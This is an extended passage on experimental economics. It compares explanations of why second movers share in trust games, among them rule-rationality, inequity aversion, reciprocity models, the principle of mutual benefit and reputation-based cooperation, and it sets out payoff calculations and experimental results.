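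An anonymous game played once is an unusual case. Outside the laboratory, a person who exploits someone often has to deal with them again, or with people who have heard about it. Following a rule against exploiting people who trust you may therefore benefit you over a lifetime, even if it loses you $15 in an experiment.

*Rule Rationality* (Aumann, 2017) begins with a puzzle about the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. As Aumann puts it, Daniel Kahneman shared the prize for showing that people are irrational, and Vernon Smith for showing that they are rational. Both could be right if people follow rules that work well in familiar settings such as markets but badly in the contrived problems that psychologists invent.

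The knave could answer that a better rule is to share unless nobody can find out. This would beat a rule without exceptions if he could always tell which occasions were safe. Suppose cheating gains him $15 each time, but costs him $100 in later dealings whenever someone discovers it. His exception pays only if he is wrong about fewer than 15% of the occasions he thinks are safe. Otherwise, he would do better to stop looking for exceptions. This is a more precise version of Hume's warning that knaves overestimate themselves.

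A rule can also be more valuable when other people know you follow it. *Rule rationality* (2016), a paper in the *International Economic Review*, studies the advantage of treating different games alike when opponents may observe that you do so. It connects act-rationality with situations in which no player could gain by moving first. The trust game isn't one of them, because Person 2 would get $25 instead of $10 if she could commit to sharing before Person 1 chose. So she would benefit if people knew she always shared, even in anonymous games. This benefit depends on others seeing what rule she follows, which brings Aumann's idea close to Gauthier's.

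In a lecture for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann argued that economists should explain how feelings such as pride and the desire for revenge evolved, rather than simply take them as given. Rule-rationality suggests one way to combine his account with Frank's. A person who feels bad when she fails to return kindness doesn't need to calculate the average value of returning it. The feeling can keep her to the rule in ordinary life, and it may persist in a laboratory.

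Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, objects to the idea that people learn to cooperate where it benefits them and then carry on from habit. A rule that applies everywhere should produce much the same behaviour everywhere, but cooperation varies with the payoffs, how much people trust each other, whether they see themselves as one group, and how much they could lose. The trust experiments fit her point. Second movers shared about half as often when Person 1 had been forced to pass, and less than half as often when the experimenter couldn't trace their choices.

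Aumann could build these conditions into the rule. "Return voluntary favours" is still a rule, and probably a more useful one than "always share". But each added condition makes the rule harder to distinguish from judging every case separately. Adding a condition about privacy is especially awkward, because a rule that makes an exception when nobody can see is the knave's rule. Like the knave, 10 of the 14 second movers in Cox and Deck's private game kept the $40.

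### Following a rule because one accepts it

Anderson doubts that self-interest can explain why people follow social norms, which are standards that members of a group share and think they ought to obey. One common explanation is fear of punishment, but punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off, so a self-interested person would leave it to others. Punishing people who fail to punish has the same problem, and in practice it is rare. She also cites research on Swiss taxpayers in which neither the chance of detection nor the size of the penalty predicted how much tax they evaded.

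Disapproval takes less effort than punishment, since people often feel it without trying. Anderson considers a passenger standing on a crowded train who could take the seat of someone who has gone to the toilet. According to the theory she criticises, he leaves the seat alone because everyone in the carriage would resent him for taking it. But she argues that if he shares their view of seat-stealing, he should reproach himself as well. Whatever leads people to condemn breaking a rule therefore also gives them a direct reason not to break it.

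Adam Smith would agree about the self-reproach, but his remarks on self-deceit suggest that self-reproach may not stop someone from taking a seat he wants. Also, disapproving of a stranger costs nothing, while sharing in the trust game costs $15, so a feeling strong enough to make someone disapprove may be too weak to make him share.

Anderson's better argument that fear of punishment can't sustain norms by itself concerns norms that nobody believes in. People may enforce such a norm as long as each thinks the others support it. She describes Timur Kuran's account of Communist Eastern Europe, where norms collapsed once it became common knowledge that most people no longer believed in them. If fear of punishment were enough, learning what others really thought wouldn't have mattered so much. At least some people must accept a norm for others to have any reason to fear breaking it.

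Anderson explains that acceptance with the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment. People who think of themselves as "we" can jointly commit to a goal or principle, and each then has a reason to do their part. A child may do her chores without expecting payment or praise, because she belongs to a family that has to keep a household going.

Anderson uses this idea to interpret another Swiss case. Residents of a possible nuclear waste site became less willing to accept the waste when the government offered compensation. She suggests that the offer led them to stop thinking as citizens who had to find a place for the waste and start asking what a clean town was worth to them.

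The theory works well for families and citizens, but it's harder to apply to anonymous strangers. Person 1 and Person 2 may see themselves as students at the same university or as partners in the game, but nothing in the instructions prompts them to. The knave can belong to any number of groups and treat them all as useful to him. Anderson explains why most people don't think like him, but she doesn't show that he is making a mistake.

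### What Vernon Smith's thesis needs

Vernon Smith is trying to explain why people share, so he doesn't need to prove that sharing is rational. People could learn rules from each other's gratitude and resentment, and keep them at some loss to themselves, even if Gauthier's inequality did not hold in any real population. Smith also doesn't need resolute choice as a theory of rationality. His second mover, who takes $25 although she prefers $40, behaves much as McClennen recommends, but she may be doing what she has learned to approve of.

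An account of rule-following has to explain how costly rules last among people who all prefer more money. Aumann's explanation is the most useful because it allows a rule to pay on average even if no one adopted it for that reason. This fits Adam Smith's warning against mistaking the purpose of a rule for its cause. Aumann's explanation would be less useful if people usually lost by following their rules in ordinary life, and the trust experiments can't show whether they do.

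The thesis depends even more on gratitude and resentment, from which the rules arise. Vernon Smith can accept Frank's claim that such feelings hold people to their commitments. He need not add that others can detect these feelings, since detection would make no difference between anonymous players. But the more the thesis relies on guilt, the closer it comes to the utility functions that Vernon Smith and Wilson object to.

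The thesis relies on Anderson's claim that accepting a rule can itself motivate people to follow it. It does not require joint commitment, because the impartial spectator can judge how one stranger treats another even if the two don't belong to any "we".

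## Rival explanations of the same behaviour

People may share with a stranger because they accept a rule, but economists have proposed several other reasons for the same choice. The forced-trust experiment is useful for comparing them. Person 2 chose between $25 for each player and $30 for herself with $15 for Person 1. When Person 1 had passed voluntarily, 65% of those in Person 2's role shared, but only 33% did when Person 1 was forced to pass.

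### Disliking inequality

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt propose that people dislike unequal payoffs, which they call inequity aversion. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The first penalty applies when she is behind and the second when she is ahead, so α is the utility she loses for each dollar she is behind, and β is the utility she loses for each dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, since people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0, which rules out people who enjoy being ahead, and less than 1, which rules out people who would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

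The model is attractive because it can explain results from very different games with two numbers per person. A Responder offered $2 out of $10 gets 2 − 6α by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so she rejects if α is more than 1/3. A Proposer whose β is more than 1/2 offers an equal split even if he has no reason to fear rejection. The model also helps explain why the Responders rejected an 8–2 division when the Proposer couldn't have offered anything else, since accepting would still have left them with less than the Proposer.

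In the forced-trust game, sharing leaves the players equal, so it is worth 25 to Person 2. Keeping puts her $15 ahead, so it is worth 30 − 15β. She shares if

25 > 30 − 15β, that is, if β > 1/3

If people care only about final payoffs, the reason Person 1 passed shouldn't affect whether the second mover shares. About the same proportion of second movers should then have shared in both versions, provided the two groups were similar. The difference between 65% and 33% therefore counts against any theory of this kind.

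The $10 game adds to the problem. Sharing is worth 25 − 10β to Person 2 and keeping is worth 40 − 40β, so Person 2 shares only if β is more than 1/2. Two-thirds of second movers shared, which suggests that two-thirds of people have a β above 1/2. But only a third of second movers who faced a compulsory pass acted as if their β was above even 1/3. The samples were small and separate, but it is hard to find one distribution of β that fits both results.

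Preferences over outcomes may still explain part of the sharing. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) describes two studies, by Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) and Cox (2004), that compared the investment game with dictator games of the same structure, in which nobody had shown trust. Reciprocity seemed to account for only a relatively small fraction of the money that second movers returned. In the forced-trust game, about half as many people shared after a compulsory pass as after a voluntary one, so unconditional concern for others or for equality could explain up to half of the sharing.

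*Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules* (Martin 2026) gives a reason to doubt that people give money in these experiments out of a concern for equality. A committed egalitarian would win as much money as she could and give it to someone much poorer than a fellow student. Instead, people give money to the person they are playing with. Fehr and Schmidt's function allows for this, because it compares a player only with the others in the game, but it doesn't explain why she should care about those people in particular.

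### Returning kindness

Other economists have let the utility function depend on intentions as well as payoffs. Matthew Rabin proposed the first such model in 1993. His players get utility from being kind to people who mean to be kind, and unkind to people who mean to be unkind. In 2004, Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger adapted the idea to games in which people move in turn.

In their version, Person 1's kindness is the difference between what he expects to give Person 2 and the midpoint of what he could have given her. Let q be the probability, as Person 2 sees it, that he expects her to share. By passing, he then expects to give her 25q + 30(1 − q), or 30 − 5q. By ending the game, he would have given her 20. The midpoint is 25 − 2.5q, so the kindness of passing is

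k = (30 − 5q) − (25 − 2.5q) = 5 − 2.5q

Her kindness is measured the same way. She can give him 25 or 15, so sharing has a kindness of 5 and keeping −5. Her utility is her money plus Y times her kindness times his kindness, k, where Y is how much she cares about reciprocity. Sharing is worth 25 + 5Yk and keeping is worth 30 − 5Yk, so she shares if Yk is more than 1/2. Since k is at least 2.5, anyone with a Y above 1/5 shares after a voluntary pass.

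When the pass is compulsory, Person 1 couldn't have given Person 2 anything else, so k is zero. Sharing is then worth 25 to her and keeping is worth 30, so she keeps the money however much she cares about reciprocity.

So the forced-trust experiment refutes only social preferences that depend on outcomes alone. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model predicts too large a difference, because a third of second movers shared when it predicts that nobody would. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's *A Theory of Reciprocity* (2006) can account for this sharing because it includes a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person responds to outcomes that nobody intended.

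Rabin's original definition of kindness leads to a paradox in the trust game. In his model, an act is kind only if the actor gives up some of his own payoff to benefit someone else. Suppose Person 1 is sure that Person 2 will share. As Sugden (2014) points out in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, passing then benefits them both, so it isn't a sacrifice and can't be kind. Person 2 therefore has no kindness to return, so she keeps the money. This means the two players can never both be certain that Person 1 will pass and Person 2 will share.

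With the forced-trust payoffs, Person 1 gets 20 from ending the game and expects 15 + 10q from passing, where q is the probability he gives to Person 2 sharing. Passing is therefore a sacrifice only if he puts q below one half, but 65% of second movers did share. Rabin's model can still explain her choice to share, since he may not have known that figure and she may have thought him pessimistic. But this explanation requires people to underestimate how willing others are to share, or to think that others underestimate it.

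Vernon Smith and Wilson have a similar problem, because they don't count a pass made only in the hope of profit as beneficent. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2022), in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit*, think Vernon Smith and Wilson can solve this problem by drawing on Adam Smith, who says that an act can express both self-love and benevolence and still deserve praise.

These models are hard to distinguish from the rule account because in both, Person 2 responds to what Person 1 could have done instead. Their predictions differ when Person 2's choice is hidden from the experimenter. Hiding it doesn't make Person 1's pass any less kind, so a reciprocal Person 2 should share as often as before, yet sharing seems to have fallen by more than half in Cox and Deck's private game. Lower expectations of each other in private wouldn't explain the fall under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's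 formula, because a lower q makes the pass kinder, so Person 2 should share more.

### Gifts, deals and vulnerability

Person 2 may be responding to something other than kindness. Cox, Kerschbamer and Neururer (2016), in *What is trustworthiness and what drives it?*, ran experiments to isolate several motives for repaying trust. In the 2014 version of the paper, Cox and colleagues distinguish three of them from unconditional concern for others:

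- **Gift-responsiveness:** he made it possible for her to gain, so she does something that benefits him.
- **Deal-responsiveness:** he made it possible for both to gain, so she makes sure that both do.
- **Vulnerability-responsiveness:** he put himself at her mercy, and she responds to that.

Besides unconditional preferences such as altruism and inequality aversion, they found that vulnerability was the most important reason for repaying trust.

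The forced-trust experiment couldn't show whether Person 2 shares to reward Person 1 or to avoid injuring him, and this result suggests that avoiding injury matters more. Vernon Smith and Wilson explain sharing mainly as gratitude for a kindness, so they may have the wrong rule. A rule against harming people who have put themselves in your power fits better and would help explain why some first movers paid to punish partners who kept the money. The mechanism could still work as Vernon Smith and Wilson describe, since people also need to know who gains and who loses to follow this rule.

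### Habit and enlightened self-interest

Leeson's *Social Cooperation and the Apparent Tension between Personal and Impersonal Exchange* reports that Vernon Smith explained behaviour in the trust game differently in 1998. He argued that evolution has prepared people for repeated exchange, and that they bring their experience of it into the laboratory. It would be surprising if people adapted perfectly to an anonymous, one-off game a few minutes after reading the instructions.

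This is similar to Vernon Smith and Wilson's later claim that players bring a social history with them, and to Aumann's rule-rationality. They differ on whether sharing is a kind of mistake. If Person 2 shares because she is used to people being able to respond, she should share less as she gets used to a game in which they can't. If she shares because she accepts a rule against exploiting people, she has no reason to stop, since she already knows that Person 1 can't respond.

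Isoni and colleagues ran a 60-round trading experiment that gives some idea of how long such habits last. Sellers who could profit by cheating dealt honestly 55% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 31% in the last 20. Among buyers, the rate fell from 40% to 26%. The decline fits the habit explanation, but a good deal of honesty remained after plenty of time to adjust. People also abandon rules when they see others break them, so the players who became less honest may not have been confused at the start.

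Like Aumann's rules, the habit would need built-in conditions to fit the forced-trust experiment. A habit of returning favours or not betraying trust would fit, but it is hard to distinguish from a learned rule.

Leeson thinks instinct explains too little, because people override their instincts every day. He argues that people share out of enlightened self-interest. Everyone benefits from the division of labour, which depends on cooperation, and each act of cheating damages it. He redraws the trust game as a series of games in which sharing raises the payoff from sharing in the next game, while cheating lowers all the payoffs. The players needn't meet again for this to work, because cheating leaves less wealth for everyone, including the cheat.

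But the cheat bears only a tiny part of that loss. Person 2 gains $15 by keeping the money in the $10 game. If the damage were spread evenly over a million people, it would have to exceed $15 million before her share outweighed her gain. Someone who gives up $15 to protect everyone else's wealth isn't being selfish. Under Leeson's theory, she also has no reason to keep the money more often in private, since the damage is the same whether or not the experimenter knows who caused it.

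Leeson suggests asking people why they cooperated. If they say they would have felt bad about cheating, that supports explanations based on feelings or instinct. If they say that everyone would lose if everyone cheated, that supports his own. He accepts that such questions have limits. One is that people also commonly defend moral rules with the second answer, so a rule-follower might well give it.

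### The principle of mutual benefit

Sugden's own explanation is closer to Vernon Smith and Wilson's. Under his principle of mutual benefit, people who enter an interaction voluntarily should do what people normally do in it, as long as the others do the same. For example, where people normally tip polite taxi drivers, a passenger with a polite driver ought to tip, but she has no duty to take a taxi. It doesn't matter whether the driver meant to be kind or just wanted the tip. This avoids Rabin's paradox, because a deal that benefits both sides can still create an obligation.

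Isoni and colleagues work out what the principle predicts when one side can cheat. Compared with staying out, let a be what the potential cheat would gain from an honest trade and b what she would gain by cheating, with b positive and larger than a. A selfish person would agree to trade and then cheat. For someone who accepts the principle, cheating also has a moral cost, m, which is zero unless most people are honest and may rise as honesty becomes more common. She behaves as follows:

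- If a is positive and m is more than b − a, she agrees to trade and does so honestly.
- If a is negative and m is more than b, she stays out.

In both cases she rejects an honest trade that would lose her money, although an altruist might accept it if the other person would gain enough.

They tested these predictions with 204 participants, who played in anonymous groups of four. In each round, an owner could sell an abstract painting to a buyer at a set price, and the trade went ahead only if both agreed. In some rounds, the rules then made both sides complete the exchange. In others, one player could take the painting without paying, or take the money without delivering the painting. Only that player knew about this option before agreeing to trade.

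| Position of the player | What players did |
|---|---|
| Would gain from honest trade, could cheat | Agreed to trade over 90% of the time; then dealt honestly in 32–42% of trades |
| Would lose from honest trade, could cheat | Stayed out 50–59% of the time; dealt honestly in 3 of 41 trades |
| Would lose from honest trade, could not cheat | Agreed to trade at most 3% of the time |

Simple altruism does not easily explain these results. Completing an unprofitable trade would have cost a player at most £1.50 and given the other at least £5.50, but hardly anyone did it. Yet about half the people who could profit only by cheating stayed out, and a third or more of those with a profitable honest trade dealt honestly when they could have made more by cheating. The principle predicts this combination. But a rule against injuring people, or a strong dislike of being ahead, could also make someone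 stay out.

Players who were free to cheat did so about equally often in a more honest market and a less honest one. This contradicts the prediction that people will cheat less when others are more honest because cheating then feels more wrong. The experimenters forced both sides to complete the exchange more often in one market, so 70% of trades there were honest, compared with 43% in the other.

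The principle also can't explain why, in the standard trust game, Person 2 shares more often after a voluntary pass than after a compulsory one. Person 1 chooses whether to enter the exchange, but Person 2 has no chance to decline, so strictly speaking the principle places no obligation on her after either kind of pass.

### Are social preferences circular?

Wilson's main complaint about social preferences is that the explanation is circular. Economists say that Person 2 shared because she preferred to, but their evidence for that preference is that she shared. Vernon Smith and Wilson illustrate this in *Humanomics* by copying a passage from Fehr and Schmidt's article and replacing "inequity aversion" with "enviousness". The equations stay the same, but the passage now describes people as suffering from envy both when they have less than others and when they have more.

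Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, treats this as a serious theory but objects that people don't envy those they think are worse off. He looked for examples of such envy in Helmut Schoeck's book on envy, which the passage cites. The closest was a Jamaican village where richer people believed that everyone else had more money, however poor the others obviously were. These richer people felt worse off, so their envy was the ordinary kind. Wirt suggests that Proposers who make generous offers feel pity or are afraid of being envied.

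Wilson (2026), in *Humanomics and Its Interlocutors*, replies that he and Vernon Smith never meant it as their own theory. They wanted to show that economists, not equations, supply the meaning, though he concedes, "Perhaps we are being too cute".

The parody is a good reply to anyone who infers a motive from an equation that fits. β measures how much money a person will give up to reduce her lead, not whether she acts out of fairness, guilt or pity. But Fehr and Schmidt's theory is not circular, because evidence can refute it. Whatever we call β, the theory predicts equal rates of sharing after voluntary and compulsory passes, and the experiment contradicts that prediction.

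Labels for motives can also matter if they lead to further predictions. A Proposer who fears envy should offer less when the Responder can't find out how much money there was to divide, while one who feels pity should offer more to someone who is visibly poor.

Defenders can also reply that a utility function only records choices, and can record any consistent ones. Suppose Person 2 always shares after a voluntary pass and never after a compulsory one. No function of the payoffs alone can represent her choices, because she ranks $25 each above the unequal division in one case and below it in the other. But if we treat "$25 each after a voluntary pass" and "$25 each after a compulsory pass" as different outcomes, a function that values the first above the unequal division and the second below it represents her choices.

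This reply is correct, but if every situation counts as a different outcome, the function fits whatever she does and predicts nothing about what she will do next. To make predictions, a theory has to limit in advance which differences matter. Fehr and Schmidt allow only payoffs to matter, while Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger add beliefs and the alternatives a person turned down.

A theory of rules needs limits too. Sugden notes that inventing a norm for each game is as trivial as inventing a preference for it. Martin, who is sympathetic to Vernon Smith and Wilson, makes the same point about tipping. Saying that Americans tip more than Europeans because they follow different rules only restates the difference.

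Wilson answers that people learn rules by continually observing each other, and that economists should study how people recognise which rules apply, though he admits this is "easier said than done". He also calls it a tautology to treat rule-following as maximising a utility function that includes norms. But Kimbrough and Vostroknutov use such a function and avoid circularity by measuring people's respect for rules in a separate task. An explanation is circular when it lacks independent evidence, whether or not it uses a utility function.

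### Prediction or interpretation?

Some of the dispute is about interpretation. Vernon Smith and Wilson discuss a 2007 model by James Cox and others in which a second mover's utility depends on gratitude and resentment towards the first mover's intentions. A model like this could predict much the same choices as Adam Smith's theory, but Vernon Smith and Wilson would still object to it, partly because of a point they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who helps an elderly person across the road satisfies a desire to help, but does it for the sake of the elderly person, not to satisfy the desire. This seems right, but both descriptions predict that the person will help, so observing who helps can't show which description is correct.

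Wilson's essay *Constrained Optimization or Observation?* opened the 2026 issue of the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* in which he, Martin and Wirt debated humanomics, his research programme with Vernon Smith. Wilson contrasts economists who start with a maximisation problem, and repair it when its predictions fail, with those who start by observing what people know and do. The two groups disagree about how to do research, but they could arrive at the same prediction.

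Martin also raises a question that does involve predictions. If moral sentiments are so powerful, why do people buy as cheaply as they can in markets? He uses the economist Philip Wicksteed's term "non-tuism" for ignoring the interests of the person you are dealing with. Someone buying canned food for a food bank may be very generous and still look for the lowest price.

Vernon Smith and Wilson report that experimental markets reach the competitive equilibrium even when traders have complete information, although they take longer to get there. So knowing who gains and who loses isn't enough to make people share, and Smith and Wilson's mechanism doesn't explain this behaviour by itself.

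Wilson replies that people regard bargaining as legitimate once rules of justice protect property and contracts. Fehr and Schmidt argue instead that market rules don't let individuals act on their social preferences, an explanation that Isoni and colleagues describe as common. If a buyer who feels bad about a bargain refuses it, someone else will take it.

The two explanations make different predictions when a single buyer and a single seller bargain over a price and each knows how much the other stands to gain. Either could make the deal more equal, so inequity-averse people should do so. On Wilson's view, the buyer and seller should still bargain hard if they regard the situation as a market.

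### An experiment to separate the accounts

Experimenters could test most of these explanations by adding three comparisons to the forced-trust game. In every version, Person 2 would choose between $25 each and $30 for herself with $15 for Person 1. Before anyone played, a separate group would read all the versions and rate how appropriate it would be for her to keep the $30. The researchers would then have to commit to a rule before seeing the choices.

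The first comparison would change only the description of the game. Some pairs would play as a buyer and a seller, and others as opponents in a contest, with the same moves and payoffs. The description might affect what Person 1 expects, so he would state how likely he thought Person 2 was to share before learning that she would see his answer. Comparing second movers who saw the same answer would hold the kindness of Person 1's pass constant.

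In the second comparison, some second movers could decline to play, and then both players would get $20. Few would decline, since playing could never give them less than $20. The third would compare people's first game with their twentieth, each against a new stranger. Second movers would never see what other second movers did, so copying couldn't make them less generous.

| Explanation | Compulsory pass | Contest instead of trade | Person 2 can decline | Twentieth game |
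|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Returning kindness | Less sharing | No change | No change | No change |
| Habit from repeated dealings | Less, if the habit is returning favours | Less, if a contest feels unfamiliar | No change | Less sharing |
| Mutual benefit | No change unless she can decline | Depends on what people normally do | More sharing | No change |
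| Learned rules | Less sharing | Less, if raters find keeping more acceptable | Depends on the ratings | No change |

The comparison between the trade and the contest matters most for Vernon Smith and Wilson. If second movers shared equally often in both, even though the raters thought keeping the money was much more acceptable in the contest, the rule account would lose its main advantage over theories of returning kindness. If they shared less often in the contest, in line with the ratings, those theories would need to include norms as well as intentions.

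The experiment would need to be much larger than earlier ones. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in sharing from 65% to 45% would require about 95 second movers in each version. Getting that many would take about 150 pairs per version if 63% of first movers passed, as they did in the original voluntary version, and more to allow for matching by Person 1's expectations.

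## Deciding whether to trust a counterpart of unknown type

Person 1 must decide whether to pass without knowing Person 2's motives. In game theory, the hidden facts that determine how she will act are called her type. They include both what benefits her and which rules of conduct she follows. Common knowledge of self-interest lets Person 1 infer that Person 2 prefers $40 to $25, and $25 to $10. He cannot infer her rules of conduct from this, because people who return kindness and people who exploit it both prefer more money to less.

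Person 1 can therefore be sure that passing helps Person 2, but he can only put a probability on her helping him in return.

### How likely sharing has to be

Let q be the probability that Person 2 shares. In the $10 game, a pass is worth 15q dollars to Person 1 on average, so it pays only if q is above 2/3.

The same reasoning works for any payoffs. Let L be what he loses if she keeps the money and G what he gains if she shares, both compared with ending the game. Passing pays on average when

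q > L / (L + G)

In the baseline of Vernon Smith and Wilson's five-game experiment, Person 1 gets $12 by ending the game and either $18 or $6 by passing. The potential loss from passing (L) and the potential gain (G) are both $6, so passing has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability of getting $18 (q) exceeds 1/2.

| Game | Break-even q | Second movers who shared | Average from passing | Sure payoff from ending |
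|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 game | 67% | 31 of 46 (67%) | $10.11 | $10 |
| $10 game, payoffs hidden | 67% | 3 of 15 (20%) | $3.00 | $10 |
| Five-game baseline | 50% | 18 of 27 (67%) | $14.00 | $12 |
| Forced-trust experiment, voluntary version | 50% | 65% | $21.50 | $20 |

At the same rate of sharing, passing was worth an extra 11 cents in the $10 game and an extra $2 in the five-game baseline, but first movers passed only slightly more often in the baseline (55% of the time, compared with 47%), and the difference could easily be chance. They may not have known how much they could expect to gain by passing. Even given the results, the true rate of sharing in the baseline could be anywhere from a little under half to about four-fifths, so passing may not have paid.

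In the game with hidden payoffs, first movers still knew their own payoffs and could have worked out that they needed q above 2/3. A third of them passed anyway and lost $7 on average. They misjudged Person 2, who couldn't see what they had given up.

The formula also treats being cheated as no worse than losing the same amount by chance. In the trust game of *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, both players get $5 if the first mover doesn't trust the second. If he does trust her, either they get $15 each or he gets $2 and she gets $28. By the formula, he should trust her if q, the probability that they get $15 each, is above 3/13, or about 23%. But if he minds being betrayed as much as losing another $3, q must be above 37.5%.

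People may also dislike not knowing the odds. *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior* uses a trust game and a public goods game to relate how people handle unknown odds to how they treat others. A first mover who dislikes such uncertainty might end the game even if his best guess for q is above the break-even point.

### How many first movers does doubt deter?

In his AdamSmithWorks essay, Vernon Smith uses his and McCabe's results for the $10 game to estimate that doubt about Person 2 deterred about a quarter of first movers. Roles were assigned at random, so first movers should have been as willing to share as second movers, 75% of whom shared. If 75% of first movers would have shared but only 50% passed, then 25% of first movers presumably didn't pass because they weren't sure that Person 2 was like them.

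The subtraction also assumes that everyone who passed would have shared. Some first movers may have passed in the hope of getting $15 but would have taken the $40 themselves if they had moved second. If so, more of the people who ended the game must have been sharers. With these figures, between 25% and 50% of first movers could have been sharers who didn't pass, so Vernon Smith's estimate is a minimum.

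It is also imprecise because it comes from only 24 pairs. Pooling the three $10 experiments gives 20%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 37%. In the five-game baseline, where a wrong guess cost $6 instead of $10, the same subtraction gives 12%.

### Learning from what a partner does

If Person 1 plays with the same Person 2 more than once, he can learn from her choices. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to be a rule-follower, who shares 90% of the time, or an opportunist, who shares 20% of the time. His q is then 55%, so passing in the $10 game is worth $8.25 on average, and in a single game he should take the $10.

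Suppose he passes anyway and she shares. Bayes' rule tells him how to revise his belief by comparing how likely each type was to do what she did:

P(rule-follower, given that she shared) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

He now expects her to share 77% of the time, so another pass is worth $11.59. If she had kept the money, the chance that she was a rule-follower would have fallen to 11%, and another pass would have been worth only $4.17.

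The first pass costs him $1.75 on average, but he learns whether she shares. There is a 55% chance that she does, in which case each later pass earns him $1.59 more than ending the game. On average, he recovers the $1.75 over two further games and makes a profit over three.

This calculation assumes opportunists act like opportunists from the start. But an opportunist who expects more games has a good reason to share now. If she shares 90% of the time in early games, as a rule-follower does, her sharing leaves Person 1's belief at 50%, where it began.

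### Cooperating to protect a reputation

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out what happens when selfish players have a reason to imitate rule-followers. Suppose Anna and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. Each gets 1 in a round where both cooperate and 0 where both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5.

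If it is common knowledge that both are selfish, cooperation unravels by backward induction, starting from the last round.

Now suppose Anna thinks there is a small probability, δ, that Ben can only play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous one. Ben is in fact selfish, but he has a lot to lose by showing it:

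1. If he defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, everyone knows that he is selfish. Both players then defect until the end, so he can't earn more than 1.5 from that point on.
2. Anna always has the option of cooperating until Ben defects. If he is a tit-for-tat player, she earns 1 a round that way. With n rounds left, she can therefore expect at least δn − 0.5.
3. Ben can earn nearly as much as Anna by playing tit-for-tat himself. Allowing for the worst that could happen along the way, he can expect at least δ(n − 2) − 3.5 if he cooperates.
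4. Cooperating is therefore better for him whenever δ(n − 2) − 3.5 is more than 1.5, which means that n is more than 2 + 5/δ.

If δ is 10%, Ben imitates a tit-for-tat player as long as more than 52 rounds remain, whether the game has 100 rounds or 1,000. Anna might still defect occasionally, but Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. In the equilibria that are best for the players, both cooperate until near the end.

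Cooperation may last much longer than this calculation suggests. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which Anna is certain that Ben plays tit-for-tat. Their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although Anna should defect only in the last one.

While Ben imitates a tit-for-tat player, Anna learns nothing about his type. Both types would have cooperated, so after 900 cooperative rounds out of 1,000 she still puts the chance that he is a rule-follower at 10%. His record is good evidence that he will cooperate in the next round, but little evidence of what he will do in the last round, when defecting can't affect later rounds.

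Higher levels of knowledge also matter more for this result than they do in a single trust game. Suppose Anna knows that Ben is selfish, but Ben isn't sure that she knows. He keeps pretending otherwise, and she pretends to believe him, because both of them earn more that way. Kreps and colleagues extend the example to further levels of knowledge and conclude that cooperation until near the end is rational as long as Ben's selfishness isn't common knowledge.

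Whether cooperation survives depends on what the players are unsure about. Suppose Anna thinks Ben might enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to defecting, but everyone knows that she is selfish. She will defect in the last round, and so will Ben, because he enjoys cooperating only with someone who cooperates. Both can foresee this, so cooperation unravels as before. It can survive if each has this kind of doubt about the other, but Kreps and colleagues can't guarantee that it will.

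So a small doubt about which rule Ben follows can achieve what a one-sided doubt about his tastes can't. This only partly fits Vernon Smith's emphasis on rules, because Kreps and colleagues add that they could have given Ben payoffs over the whole game that made tit-for-tat his best strategy. The important feature of tit-for-tat is its response to earlier play, which an economist can write into a utility function.

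Experiments give the model reasonable support. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used an eight-round lending game in which borrowers could repay a loan or keep the money. A small proportion of borrowers had payoffs that made repaying the better choice. The model predicts that the other borrowers will repay at first and default more and more often later, and participants' behavior roughly matched this prediction.

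Camerer and Weigelt suggest that the remaining differences arose because players arrived with a "homemade prior" of about 17% that others would cooperate even when it didn't pay. That is far below the two-thirds of second movers who shared in the $10 game, but a low prior can have a large effect when more rounds remain. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model directly and also found that it predicted behaviour well.

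The model assumes, without explaining why, that some people might be rule-followers. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman uses an evolutionary model that includes selfish, calculating players to try to explain where this uncertainty about types comes from.

### Matching cooperators without telling them

If players can pretend to be cooperative in early rounds, an experimenter who wants to observe their types has to remove the reason to pretend. Rigdon, McCabe and Vernon Smith (2007), in *Sustaining Cooperation in Trust Games*, did this in a 20-round experiment by pairing cooperative players with each other without telling players about the matching. Players who knew about it might have cooperated just to get better partners.

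Vernon Smith and Wilson recall that many seminar participants and referees couldn't see why this was kept from the subjects, and that the arguments delayed publication by several years.

The 124 students played with the same payoffs as in the forced-trust experiment, but in experimental dollars worth five cents each. After every round, a computer scored first movers by how often they had passed in the last five rounds, and second movers by how often they had shared in their last five chances to do so. The computer used these scores to choose partners in the sorted sessions and paired people at random in the others.

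By the last five rounds, first movers passed nearly twice as often in the sorted sessions as in the random ones. Second movers also shared more often in the sorted sessions, though the two gaps developed differently.

| Rounds | Passed, sorted | Passed, random | Shared after a pass, sorted | Shared after a pass, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 54% | 51% | 51% | 47% |
| 6–10 | 50% | 37% | 73% | 43% |
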